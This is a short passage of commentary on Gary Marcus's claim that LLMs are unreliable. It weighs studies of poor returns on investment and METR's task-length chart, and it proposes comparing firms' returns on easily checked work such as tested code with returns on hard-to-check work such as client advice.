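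Marcus's main criticism is that LLMs are unreliable. In November 2026 he wrote that he had long warned about this, and that many studies showing poor returns on investment seemed to confirm it. In a CNBC interview that month he also cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers that found limited productivity gains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*. This is consistent with his earlier objection to METR's chart, that a 50% success rate shows nothing about reliable performance.

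OpenAI's figures support him on the short 80% task lengths. But returns would also be poor if agents worked well and most firms had barely begun to use them, so the studies he cites can't establish unreliability as the cause. A better test would look at firms that already use agents heavily, and compare jobs where mistakes are easy to find, such as code with good tests, with jobs where they aren't, such as advice to clients. If unreliability is the main obstacle, returns should be good in the first kind of job and poor in the second, whereas if the main obstacle is low adoption, these firms should see good returns in both.
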